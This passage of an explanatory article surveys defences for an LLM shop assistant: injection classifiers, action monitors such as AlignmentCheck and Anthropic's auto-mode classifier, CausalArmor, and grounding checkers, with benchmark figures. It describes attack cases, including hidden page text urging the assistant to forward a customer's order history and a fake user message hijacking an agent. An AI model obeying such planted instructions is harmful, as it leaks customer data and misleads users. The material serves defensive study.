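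Llama Prompt Guard 2, from 2025, has no injection label. It marks text as malicious only if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions. Meta found the old objective "too broad to be useful", according to hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a copy of Meta's card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) adds that the earlier classifier raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for.

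This is the recipe problem again, and Meta stopped trying to solve it with this tool. That leaves the shop partly exposed, because version 2 should flag page A's hidden line if it tells the assistant to disregard its instructions, but a polite request to send the order history to an outside address is outside the classifier's scope.

Both versions read at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* advises developers to split longer texts and scan the pieces in parallel. A refund page of 2,000 tokens would need four scans. Each scan adds another chance of a false alarm, and splitting the text may separate an instruction from an earlier paragraph it needs to make sense.

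The 86-million-parameter model of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 handles several languages and takes about 92 milliseconds per scan, while the 22-million-parameter model is mainly for English and takes about 19. Meta trained both with an extra penalty for overconfidence on harmless examples, and changed how they split text into tokens so that odd spacing is less likely to fool them.

The figures below are all from Meta's own tests.

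| Version | Test | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Injections from the same sources as the training data | 99.5% | 0.8% |
| 1 | Injections hidden in documents, from a separate dataset | 71.4% | 1.0% |
| 1 | Jailbreaks, private English test | 21.2% | 1.0% |
| 2 (86M) | Jailbreaks, private English test | 97.5% | 1.0% |
| 2 (22M) | Jailbreaks, private English test | 88.7% | 1.0% |

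The improvement from 21.2% to 97.5% is on explicit jailbreaks, the task Meta narrowed the model to, so it doesn't show how often version 2 would catch an instruction hidden in a refund page. Version 1's 71.4% comes closer to measuring that, and it is much lower than the same model's score on familiar data. Meta reports the larger model's AUC, a measure of accuracy across all thresholds, as 0.998 in the model card but 0.98 in the LlamaFirewall paper.

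Meta tested version 2 of Prompt Guard on attacks inside tool results. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 realistic agent tasks with planted instructions, and ran the detector over saved conversations from ten models. The 86M model reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%. The model card reports a larger effect, with 81% of attacks prevented at a threshold that reduces task completion by 3%. Chennabasappa and colleagues caution that the attacks were all of one narrow type, and that Prompt Guard alone may not be enough against more varied ones.

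### An LLM as judge of a tool result

A larger LLM can make the part of the decision that Meta removed from Prompt Guard. The developer gives it the customer's request, the tool result and a written definition of a planted instruction, then asks whether the result contains text meant to make the assistant do something the customer didn't request. In the kettle example, the LLM would receive the question about return periods along with page A. It can then recognise that forwarding an order history has nothing to do with return periods, even if the hidden line is polite.

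The same method can handle the recipe, since the judge can identify that the customer asked for it and that the oven instructions are meant for her. The judge can also return the suspicious passage with its verdict so that the software can remove it.

But poisoned text can influence the judge that reads it, just as it can influence a guard model, and an attacker who expects a judge can write for both. Calling a large model for every tool result is also slow and expensive. In *CausalArmor*, Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) compared several defences and found that those that cleaned or verified content at every step gave strong protection but added long delays and sometimes removed information the agent needed.

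### Checking the action instead of the text

Another approach lets the agent read the page and then checks its proposed next action, which is often easier to judge than the hidden instruction.

Meta's AlignmentCheck, part of its LlamaFirewall toolkit, looks for hidden instructions by checking whether an agent is pursuing a goal the user didn't set. After each step, the software gives a judge model the user's original request, the record of the agent's earlier steps and the action the agent has just chosen. The judge writes a short observation and some reasoning, then gives its conclusion. Under its instructions, an action is acceptable if it is related to the request or if the judge is unsure about it.

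In an example from Chennabasappa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to buy costumes and other items. One search result contains a line written to look like a new message from the user, asking for a list of saved apartments, and the agent complies. Listing apartments is harmless in itself and is suspicious only because the user asked for something else. All six judge models flagged it, although the smallest, with one billion parameters, gave an explanation that described a different action.

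Larger judges did better overall. On Meta's own set of 600 scenarios, half of them malicious, Llama 4 Maverick caught over 83% of the hijacked agents with a false alarm rate of 2.5%. On AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 2.9%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 47.7% to 43.1%. Adding Prompt Guard 2 lowered the attack success rate further, to 1.75%. These figures may overstate how well the method works, because Meta counted an attack as stopped if either tool flagged the conversation at any point, even after the harmful step, when a flag in live use would be too late.

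AlignmentCheck reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, because the reasoning often includes why the agent is acting, such as an instruction it found on a website. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a similar check that doesn't read the agent's explanations. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks the user to approve risky actions. Users were accepting 93% of these requests, so in auto mode a classifier approves or blocks the actions instead. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't justify a bad action to the classifier, and removes the tool results because they can contain planted instructions.

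Anthropic's choice looks safer against page A, because the classifier can detect the leak without reading the page or the agent's explanation.

The drawback is that the classifier sometimes can't identify where the agent got a detail. If the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number found in a search from one the agent made up.

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no filter, tuned to block too much, checks every action that reaches it and sends only the flagged ones to a slower stage with reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions let through, from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. None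 of these sets directly tests planted instructions, though the leak attempts resemble what page A is designed to do. Microsoft has a related control in preview, called task adherence, which checks whether an agent is keeping to its assigned task.

CausalArmor, from Kim and colleagues, replaces the judge's opinion with a measurement. When the agent proposes a risky action $Y$, such as sending a message, the software removes one piece $X$ of the context $C$ and measures how much less likely the action becomes:

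$$\Delta_X = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

It does this for the user's request $U$ and for each untrusted passage $S$, then divides each result by the length of $Y$ in tokens, written $\bar{\Delta}$. It flags a passage when

$$\bar{\Delta}_S > \bar{\Delta}_U - \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a margin the developer sets. With $\tau = 0$, the software flags any passage that influenced the action more than the user's request did.

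Suppose the probability that the assistant proposes to send the order history away is 0.6. It falls to 0.5 without the customer's question and to 0.001 without page A. Before the division by length, the question's influence is $\log(0.6/0.5)$, or about 0.2, and page A's is $\log(0.6/0.001)$, or about 6.4. These numbers are invented, but Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in AgentDojo, where the user's request mattered most in normal use and the planted passage did in successful attacks.

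CausalArmor needs probabilities that many commercial models don't provide, so it estimates them with a smaller open model. In the paper's tests, models with more than 12 billion parameters worked nearly as well as the ideal measurement.

One of those tests resembles the shop. A retail agent worked through 115 tasks while an attacking LLM read the conversation and planted tailored instructions in the product catalogue. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, the defence cut the attack success rate from 88.9% to 3.7%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. Responses took 38% longer. PIGuard, a trained classifier, cut the attack success rate to 5.6%, but the share of tasks completed dropped to 55.1%.

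Kim and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the chance that an attack succeeds during a conversation of $T$ steps:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) \le T \cdot |\mathcal{Y}_{\text{mal}}| \cdot e^{-(\beta + \gamma)}$$

Here $|\mathcal{Y}_{\text{mal}}|$ is the number of harmful actions available, $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action when no untrusted text is present, and $\gamma$ measures how far the cleaned text favours the right action over a harmful one. The bound holds only if $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both positive, so it assumes that the cleaning works, which is much of what an attacker would try to prevent. The researchers warn that an attacker might spread the influence over several passages, and they advise against relying on CausalArmor alone.

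The method may also wrongly flag legitimate delegation. If the customer tells the assistant to follow the steps on the returns page, the page should strongly influence what the assistant does, and the comparison could flag that influence. CausalArmor would never run the comparison for a planted instruction to quote 90 days, because the instruction leads only to an answer, which the usual settings don't treat as a risky action.

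### What happens after a flag

The main responses to a flag differ in how much the model still gets to read and in what a false alarm costs.

| Response | Example | Result for page A | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the request | Prompt Shields in blocking mode | The customer gets no answer | She gets no answer for no reason |
| Drop the page | Prompt Guard in LlamaFirewall | The assistant answers from the other pages | A useful page is missing |
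| Clean the passage | CausalArmor | The hidden line goes and the refund text stays | The cleaner may remove useful text |
| Add a warning | Claude Code auto mode | The model reads the page with a warning attached | Little, as the text is still there |
| Refuse the action | Claude Code auto mode | The order history stays in the shop | The agent has to find another way |

Dropping the page works for the shop's refund search, where several pages cover the same rule. It works less well for the order record, which has no second copy. Cleaning such text instead keeps more of the information. CausalArmor gives a separate LLM the flagged passage, the user's request and the proposed action, and asks it to remove the instruction but keep the facts. The agent then chooses its action again from the cleaned version. This kind of cleaner would leave page B's false return period in place, because it looks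 like a fact.

Cleaning the page may not be enough if the agent has already read it. The agent's earlier reasoning can still contain the attacker's goal, and it may propose the same action again. CausalArmor therefore also replaces the agent's reasoning after the planted passage with a placeholder. Without this step, the average attack success rate in the CausalArmor tests rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. LlamaFirewall avoids the problem when Prompt Guard detects the page on arrival, because the page never enters the agent's context. If AlignmentCheck detects a hijacked agent later, LlamaFirewall stops the run.

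In Anthropic's auto mode, a detector called a probe scans files, web pages and other tool results before the agent reads them. If something looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the software still passes the result on, but with a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. False alarms therefore do little harm, but the model that the attacker is trying to influence decides what to do. Anthropic gives no detection rate for the probe, and relies on the action classifier to catch attacks that get past the warning.

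When that classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If no user is available, the software ends the session.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode, and Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, reported on the test in August 2026. None of 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three recent Claude models. Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but he had reservations. The test covered the models, the warnings and the action classifier together, so it can't show how much of the protection came from the warnings.

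## How does a fact checker compare an answer with its source documents?

Even after a prompt shield removes page A's hidden line, the assistant can still give the customer a wrong answer. LLMs sometimes add details that the retrieved pages don't contain, or combine two pages incorrectly, even without an attacker. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, and the fact checker is meant to catch them.

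### What counts as support

A claim is grounded if the document entails it, meaning that anyone who accepts the document must also accept the claim. A refund page that allows returns of "all footwear within 30 days" entails that customers can return shoes within 30 days. It doesn't entail that returns are free, because the page could be accurate even if the shop charges for postage.

A claim is grounded if the source documents support it, whether or not it is true. If the assistant correctly adds that the kettle has a two-year guarantee, the claim is still ungrounded unless one of the pages mentions the guarantee. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend this strictness with the example of a subscription plan. Whether a plan includes priority email support varies between plans and changes over time, so the answer should come from the company's documents rather than the model's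 training data. The shop's return period is the same sort of fact, but under this rule the false answer "90 days" also counts as grounded, because page B supports it.

Yu and colleagues' checker, RT4CHART, labels each claim in an answer as entailed, contradicted or baseless. The claim "You have 90 days" is contradicted if the source page gives 30 days, and a promise of free postage is baseless if no page mentions postage. Many other checkers merge the last two labels into one, "unsupported".

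People often disagree about whether a document entails a claim. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, give the example of a claim that follows from a news article only if the reader knows that "United" and the "Red Devils" are the same football club. Rounding can also cause disagreement, such as when the document gives 1000.3 and the claim gives 1000. Two annotators reviewed each of 344 difficult cases and initially agreed on only 52%.

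### From an answer to a verdict

A typical checker splits the answer into claims and the documents into chunks. It scores every claim against every chunk, combines the scores, and compares the result with a threshold.

Suppose the assistant tells a customer, "You can return shoes within 30 days and we pay the postage." The refund page is split into three chunks, and none of them mentions postage. The scores below are invented, and a score of 1 means full support.

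| Text checked | Chunk 1: the 30-day limit | Chunk 2: packing and labels | Chunk 3: when refunds arrive | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| "You can return shoes within 30 days" | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| "We pay the postage" | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The whole sentence scores 0.62 because much of it matches chunk 1, so it passes a threshold of 0.5. After the split, the postage claim scores no higher than 0.14 against any chunk, and the checker flags it. One common way to combine the scores is

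$$s(A) = \min_i \max_j M(D_j, c_i)$$

where $M(D_j, c_i)$ is the score of claim $c_i$ against chunk $D_j$. The checker takes the highest score across chunks because one supporting passage is enough. It takes the lowest across claims because one unsupported claim is enough to mislead the customer. Averaging the two claims instead would give about 0.56, and the false promise would pass.

Splitting can also prevent a false alarm. If the page did promise free postage, but in chunk 3, no single chunk would support the whole sentence, and the checker might flag a correct answer. If the claims were checked separately, each would match a chunk.

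Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "we pay the postage" should become "the shop pays the postage when a customer returns shoes". RT4CHART's splitting step keeps negations, quantities, times and hedges, because dropping a "not" or a "usually" would change the claim. The LLM that does the splitting never receives the documents, so they can't influence how it words the claims.

Even a short answer can require many comparisons. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) cites a test set of biographies of 110 to 150 words, each containing 26 to 41 separate facts. Checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons per biography, which is expensive if a large LLM makes each one.

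### How MiniCheck learned to check every fact

Tang and colleagues built MiniCheck to make these comparisons cheaply. It takes a document $D$ and a claim $c$ and returns a support score:

$$M(D, c) \in [0, 1]$$

A claim counts as supported if its score is above 0.5. If there are several documents, MiniCheck uses the highest score. The researchers chose 0.5 because it is the middle of the range, and found that small changes to it rarely matter, since most checkers give scores close to 0 or 1.

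Training data was the harder problem, because existing entailment examples didn't resemble the long documents and multi-part sentences involved in checking an LLM's answers, and labelling real errors by hand is slow. Tang and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 to build about 14,000 examples in two ways.

One method starts from a human-written claim. GPT-3.5 splits it into individual facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the shop, the fact might be "she can return the boots free of charge", and the sentences might be "returns are free on orders over £50" and "her order, a pair of boots, came to £80". GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all the sentences. No single sentence supports the fact, so a model that looks for one matching sentence will fail on this example.

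GPT-4 makes a near miss by rewriting the document without one sentence of a pair. Without the price of the boots, the document is still about free returns but no longer shows that this customer qualifies. GPT-4 then checks that the remaining text doesn't support the fact in some other way. The researchers also combined the individual facts into smaller claims, so the same document supports some claims and not others. A model can't get these examples right just by checking whether the claim and the document share a topic.

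The other method starts from real documents. The researchers split each document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in one sentence. They then remove sentences from each part one at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary the remaining text no longer supports. They also pair each summary with the document's other two parts, which may repeat some of its facts in different words.

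The best version of MiniCheck is a fine-tuned Flan-T5, a Google language model, with 770 million parameters. Its training set combined the synthetic examples with 21,000 from ANLI, an older entailment dataset. Without the synthetic data, the model's average score on the benchmark described below fell from 74.7 to 59.9. The synthetic data helped despite errors in its automatic labels. Three of the researchers checked 80 examples by hand and found that about 80% of the labels were right.

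MiniCheck is trained to check every fact in a sentence, so splitting may be unnecessary. Tang and colleagues found that splitting claims lowered MiniCheck's score by 1.4 points and raised GPT-4's by 0.3, while multiplying the cost by two to four. The shoe sentence therefore needs splitting if the checker tends to give partial matches high scores. With MiniCheck, the main reason to split it is to find out which half is wrong, since the model gives a score with no explanation.

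### What "GPT-4-level" meant in 2024, and where the benchmark stands now

Tang and colleagues also assembled LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that originally combined ten datasets with human labels. The claims come mostly from LLMs and other text generators, and the documents include news stories, interviews, council meetings and web pages. The benchmark uses balanced accuracy, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight:

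$$\mathrm{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of unsupported claims flagged} + \text{share of supported claims passed}\right)$$

MiniCheck scored 74.7%, GPT-4 scored 75.3%, and AlignScore, the best earlier specialised checker, scored 70.4%. Random guessing would score 50%. Checking the 13,000 test examples cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

The cost saving is impressive, but GPT-4-level accuracy was not very high. If 40 of the shop's next 1,000 claims are unsupported, a checker that is right 75% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims would catch 30 of the 40 and wrongly flag 240 of the 960 supported claims. Results also varied widely between datasets. MiniCheck scored 86.2% on REVEAL, which tests claims against Wikipedia passages, but only 59.0% on ExpertQA, where specialists wrote the questions. GPT-4 scored about the same on ExpertQA, at 59.2%.

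The benchmark has since grown to eleven datasets. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks a larger model, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, first. Its developer, Bespoke Labs, reports a score of 77.4% and a delay of about 200 milliseconds in *Bespoke MiniCheck*. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, April 2026) reports 78.1% for a model with only one billion parameters, compared with 75.9% for GPT-4o and 77.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

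ThinknCheck writes a short explanation before its verdict. A version trained to give only the verdict scored 57.5%, so the explanation seems to help a small model considerably. But ThinknCheck was trained on the benchmark's own development set, with explanations from GPT-4o-mini, whereas the leaderboard tests models without such training. Its 0.7-point lead over Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B is therefore weak evidence that it's the better checker.

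Scores on other tests are less encouraging. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, Rao and colleagues measured 64.7% for ThinknCheck and 50% for the 7B MiniCheck, which is no better than chance. They also turned school maths problems into claims, and both models were right only slightly more than half the time. These checkers therefore can't be relied on to verify arithmetic, such as when an assistant subtracts a postage charge from a price and tells a customer "you'll get £42 back".

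Since 2024, the best large general-purpose models have pulled ahead of MiniCheck. *InFi-Check* (2026) compares checkers on six datasets using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. GPT-5 scored 85.9, GPT-4.1 84.8, MiniCheck 81.4 and GPT-4o 78.0. MiniCheck is still good for its price, but a "GPT-4-level" checker is not necessarily close to the best available anymore.

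### Entailment models and embedding similarity

Researchers were training entailment models long before LLMs became common. An entailment model estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. MiniCheck is an entailment model trained on data designed for checking LLM answers, and that data matters more than size. An older model with 11 billion parameters and 1.7 million training examples scored only 61.0% on LLM-AggreFact.

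Embedding similarity is a cheaper method. The software turns the answer and each document into embedding vectors, as the retrieval step does, and flags the answer if no document is close enough:

$$S = 1 - \max_{d} \cos(\phi(r), \phi(d))$$

Here $r$ is the answer, $d$ is a document and $\phi$ is the encoder. In the shop example, "You have 90 days to return a kettle" and "you have 30 days to return a kettle" contradict each other, but they share their topic and nearly all their words. Their embeddings are therefore likely to be very close, so this comparison can miss the contradiction.

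Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, measured how much this matters by using conformal prediction, a way of choosing a threshold that guarantees a detection rate. The method takes $n$ answers known to contain hallucinations, scores them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is

$$\hat{\tau} = s_{(\lceil (n+1)\alpha \rceil)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of hallucinations the developer is willing to miss. With 595 answers and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 30th lowest score. The detector should then catch at least 95% of new hallucinations, as long as they resemble the ones used to set the threshold. The remaining question is how many good answers it flags as well. Sinha tested a combination of embedding similarity, an entailment score and a word-by-word similarity score.

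| Test set | Source of the errors | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Six LLMs, including GPT-4 | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The method worked perfectly on artificial errors but was useless on ChatGPT's, where it flagged every good answer. Embedding similarity alone also had a false alarm rate of 100% on HaluEval, as did a newer and larger OpenAI encoder. Swapped answers are easier to detect because they are usually about something else, while an LLM's own mistakes tend to stay on topic. The shop would therefore learn very little from a vendor's test on swapped answers.

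The 50% false alarm rate on WikiBio is uncertain because about 92% of the texts contain hallucinations, which leaves only roughly 20 without them to measure it on. A general entailment score also failed on HaluEval, but combining two entailment models lowered the false alarm rate to 57%. None of these models had MiniCheck's specialised training, so the result may not apply to it.

Sinha also asked GPT-4o-mini to judge the HaluEval answers. It caught only 67% of the hallucinations, but its false alarm rate was 7%, which he takes as proof that a model can solve the task by reasoning. He estimates that embeddings set to catch the same 67% would have a false alarm rate of about 78%, so GPT-4o-mini is clearly better.

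### Token-level detectors for long documents

Many small checkers can read only about 8,000 tokens, but contracts often run to 15,000 or 30,000. If the software cuts off the rest, the checker may not receive the clause that decides whether the answer is right. Splitting the contract into chunks lets the checker read all of it, but a claim may depend on a definition in one section and an exception in another, and the verdicts on different chunks can conflict.

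Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Faithful*, built a detector that can process up to 32,000 tokens at once. It takes the documents, the question and the answer, in that order, and labels each token of the answer as supported or hallucinated. The application can then highlight the flagged words for the reader or block the whole answer. In the shoe example, a good detector would flag only "and we pay the postage".

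Accepting longer input wasn't enough. A model trained to fill in missing words can usually predict them from the words nearby, so it learns little about using distant text. In long documents, Liu and colleagues hid words in the second half that also appeared in the first half, so that the model had to use text from far back to restore them. This helped it connect passages up to about 2,000 tokens apart, but it still had difficulty beyond about 4,000.

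The researchers tested the detector on 337 answers about documents averaging 17,500 tokens, with invented errors added to half the answers. It found 55% of the hallucinated content, compared with 6% for a detector limited to 8,000 tokens, which had to truncate 95% of the samples. They attribute the gap to evidence lost in truncation. This is only part of an explanation, because a strict checker should flag any claim it can't find evidence for, and the 8,000-token detector left most of the hallucinated content unflagged.

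Even the longer model missed nearly half the errors. On short documents, its F1 for whole answers was 77.0, slightly below the competing model's 79.2. The shop would gain nothing from this model unless its documents grew much longer. For users with long documents, the main attraction is speed, since the model checks an answer against 24,000 tokens in about 63 milliseconds.

### RT4CHART checks the parts, then the whole

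RT4CHART combines chunk-by-chunk checking with a second reading of all the source text. An LLM first compares each claim with overlapping chunks of 25 sentences, and the software merges the verdicts into a provisional label. The label is "contradicted" if any chunk contradicts the claim, "entailed" if none contradicts it and at least one supports it, and "baseless" otherwise.

This differs from taking the highest support score, which would let a claim pass on one favourable chunk even if another contradicted it.

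The LLM then judges the claim again using the full text. If a chunk seemed to support or contradict the claim, the LLM receives that chunk as a hint about where to look, but it must find the evidence again in the full text. Otherwise, it searches without a hint. One contradicted or baseless claim is enough to flag the whole answer.

Yu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a small example, an answer about a free trial. The answer claims that verified new users can get a single seven-day extension. One sentence in the policy limits extensions to the free trial, another requires new users to verify their identity, and a third gives the length of the extension. No chunk contains all three sentences, so the claim first looks baseless. The second reading combines them and changes the label to "entailed". The answer also promises priority email support, which remains baseless because the policy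 never mentions it.

RT4CHART caught 72% of the answers with hallucinations in RAGTruth++, a relabelled set of 408 answers, and 84.5% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 0.776. The best competitor, a commercial detector from Vectara, raised no false alarms but caught only 27%, for an F1 of 0.424.

Most of that advantage seems to come from using an LLM at all. GPT-4o mini, the model inside RT4CHART, reached an F1 of 0.727 on the same answers with a single prompt and no splitting. The extra steps help much more with locating the error, raising the F1 for marking the right words from 0.081 to 0.404. The second reading of the full text added 0.036 to the F1 on this set and nothing on a larger one.

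Changing the LLM can also change the balance between missed errors and false alarms. On the larger set, replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 raised the detection rate from 92% to 99%, but the share of flags that were wrong rose from 22% to 34%. With GPT-4o mini, each answer costs about one cent to check. Yu and colleagues recommend the tool for audits after a change to the prompt, the retrieval system or the model, and advise against using it to replace human review where mistakes are serious.

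### Microsoft's groundedness detection can rewrite the answer

Microsoft offers a grounding check as a service called groundedness detection, which it announced together with the version of Prompt Shields that scans documents. The application sends the answer and a list of grounding sources. It can also specify whether the task is a summary or a question and answer, and choose a medical or general setting. The service's response includes a true-or-false verdict and the percentage of the text that is ungrounded. In the 2024 version, developers who wanted an explanation had to connect a GPT-4o model, which Microsoft said made the check slower.

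Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, also from 2024, limited the sources to 55,000 characters and the answer to 7,500. The shop's refund pages would fit easily, but a 30,000-token contract probably wouldn't. The service supports only English.

In September 2024, *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024) announced a preview of a feature that rewrites ungrounded text before the user sees it. In Microsoft's example, an answer gives the latest product as "SuperWidget v2.1", and the service changes the number to match the source, which gives v2.2. This method suits contradictions because the source contains the right value. The source for the shoe sentence has no postage policy to copy, so the safest correction would be to delete the promise.

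Correction changes the answer to match the sources, whether or not they are accurate. If page B were the only source, correction could change a correct "30 days" to "90 days". The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reports that Microsoft doesn't claim the feature guarantees accuracy.

### Errors in the answer key

All of these scores depend on human labels, and the labels contain many mistakes. RAGTruth, one of the most widely used test sets, contains answers that LLMs wrote from supplied documents, and people marked the hallucinated passages by hand. When annotators rechecked 408 of the answers to create RAGTruth++, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865.

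Yu and colleagues relabelled a larger part of RAGTruth, 2,675 answers. An LLM flagged 1,546 of them as mislabelled, and two of the researchers reviewed each one. After the review, 1.68 times as many answers were labelled as containing hallucinations, including 676 that originally had no marked error. Many of the missed errors are small. In one case, the source reports that 95 passengers and 5 crew fell ill, but the answer gives 100 passengers and 5 crew.

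If an error in an answer is left unlabelled, a checker that flags it is scored as raising a false alarm, while a checker that misses it is scored as correct. Sinha's false alarm rate of 88% on RAGTruth may therefore be too high, since some of the answers counted as good probably contained errors.

The new labels are also open to dispute. The largest group of added errors, 39%, are unsupported generalisations. One example is calling a country a "common route" when the source describes it only as the easiest place to cross from, and reasonable annotators could disagree about that. Yu and colleagues also used an LLM to decide which labels to review, which may favour LLM-based checkers like their own. Seo and colleagues found much less wrong with RAGTruth in a balanced sample of 100 claims. They set aside seven as ambiguous, and the number of supported claims stayed at 50.

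Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples from 14 test sets, including RAGTruth and most of LLM-AggreFact, and judged 6.7% mislabelled and another 9.1% ambiguous. In some of the mislabelled examples, annotators had marked supported claims as unsupported. Every checker scored higher after the corrections, but the 7B MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among nine models. It had been 0.7 points ahead of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and finished 4.2 points behind. ThinknCheck's lead over the same MiniCheck model on LLM-AggreFact is also 0.7 points, which is too small to rank the two while the labels contain this many errors.

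## What happens when the source document is itself false?

Suppose the customer asks how long she has to return her kettle, and the search retrieves page B, which gives a false return period of 90 days. The assistant answers, "You have 90 days," and the fact checker passes the answer because page B supports it.

If all the documents are true, every claim they entail is also true, so a grounding check protects the customer from wrong answers. An attacker who edits a document removes that protection without interfering with the check.

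The verdict may change if the search also retrieves an accurate page that gives 30 days. MiniCheck would pass both "30 days" and "90 days", because each is supported by a page, while the chunk-by-chunk stage of RT4CHART would flag both, because each is also contradicted by a page. Neither method can pick the right answer, but RT4CHART at least alerts the shop that its pages disagree. If page B is the only retrieved page that gives a return period, RT4CHART has no disagreement to flag.

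### What a grounding check still catches

A grounding check can catch the effects of some planted instructions, even though it doesn't look for the instructions themselves. Suppose page A's hidden line tells the assistant to answer every question about returns by saying that the shop has closed. If the assistant obeys, its answer contains a claim that no page supports, and a strict checker flags it.

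A lenient fact checker might not flag the claim that the shop has closed. The hidden line ordering the model to announce a closure is part of a grounding document, and its wording closely matches the claim, even though the order doesn't entail that the shop has closed. The shop can reduce this risk by withholding from the fact checker any page that its prompt shield has flagged.

The grounding check misses attacks that don't change the answer. The attack in the original page A can succeed even when the answer is correct and fully grounded, because the check doesn't cover the tool call that sends the order history away. The check also misses omissions. If a planted instruction gets the assistant to leave out the rule that the box must be unopened, the source still supports everything that remains in the answer.

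### Fact-checking systems that read false evidence

Researchers have measured the effect of false sources on systems that retrieve evidence to judge whether a public claim is true. PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues, introduced the standard attack, which uses a handful of false texts written for one question.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, tested such systems on 638 claims about politics, celebrities, science, medicine, history and everyday life. They gave each system the same three documents per claim, and replaced none, one, two or all three with poisoned ones. The system then chose one of six labels, five ranging from true to false and one for uncertain cases.

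Two of the four attacks closely resemble pages A and B. One embeds an instruction to ignore the other evidence and give a particular verdict. The other takes a real document and changes decisive facts, such as a date or an amount, while keeping its style and apparent source. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy when it judges the claim in a single step and when it works inside STEEL, a system that assesses the evidence in stages and keeps the final decision separate from the raw documents.

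| Poisoned documents | Single step, planted instruction | STEEL, planted instruction | Single step, altered facts | STEEL, altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 50.2% | 53.9% | 50.2% | 53.9% |
| 1 of 3 | 40.9% | 52.5% | 38.7% | 32.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 7.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 17.1% |
| 3 of 3 | 1.9% | 42.8% | 18.2% | 6.3% |

STEEL resists planted instructions very well but does worse than the single step against altered facts. A team that tested only planted instructions would choose STEEL and be more exposed to page B. Altered facts were also the most damaging attack on average across both models and all four methods. When all three documents were poisoned, accuracy was 9.2% with altered facts and 14.6% with planted instructions.

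More elaborate reasoning didn't reliably help either. SAFE, which splits a claim into separate facts and checks each one, fell from 49.2% to 16.8% with GPT-5.4 when one document in three had altered facts. RAFTS, which builds an argument for the claim and another against it, fell from 51.7% to 9.2%. One possible reason is that RAFTS devotes a whole argument to a single false document, although Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

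These drops look worse than they are, because a system gets no credit for choosing "mostly true" when the right label is "true". With partial credit for nearby labels, RAFTS fell from 82.5 to 61.4 in the same test. The six-way task is also hard without an attack, and the best system was right only 54% of the time. Systems still got some answers right when every document was poisoned, partly because the models had learned some of the facts in training, but that is unlikely to help with a small shop's return period.

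False evidence can also do damage during training. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) used an LLM to write five misleading sentences for each training claim in two datasets, RAWFC and LIAR-RAW. One true claim was that Amazon had asked the public for donations to fund sick pay. The planted sentences denied it, cited an authority against it, offered another explanation, narrowed its scope or reported that no record of it existed.

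In LIAR-RAW, the planted sentences made up 7.4% of the evidence but up to 35.2% of the search results. The classifier's F1 fell from 0.280 to 0.148, a relative loss of 46.9%. On RAWFC, which has three labels instead of six, the largest loss was 15.2%. Those figures come from single runs, but averages over five runs also show a loss of about half on LIAR-RAW.

Qazi and colleagues planted sentences only in the training evidence and left the test evidence clean. The classifier performed badly because it had learned from bad examples, not because it retrieved false evidence while checking a claim, so the 46.9% doesn't estimate what page B would do to a working assistant. The retrieval figure is more relevant to the shop, because text written for a particular question can fill far more of the search results than its share of the collection suggests.

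### The voting argument

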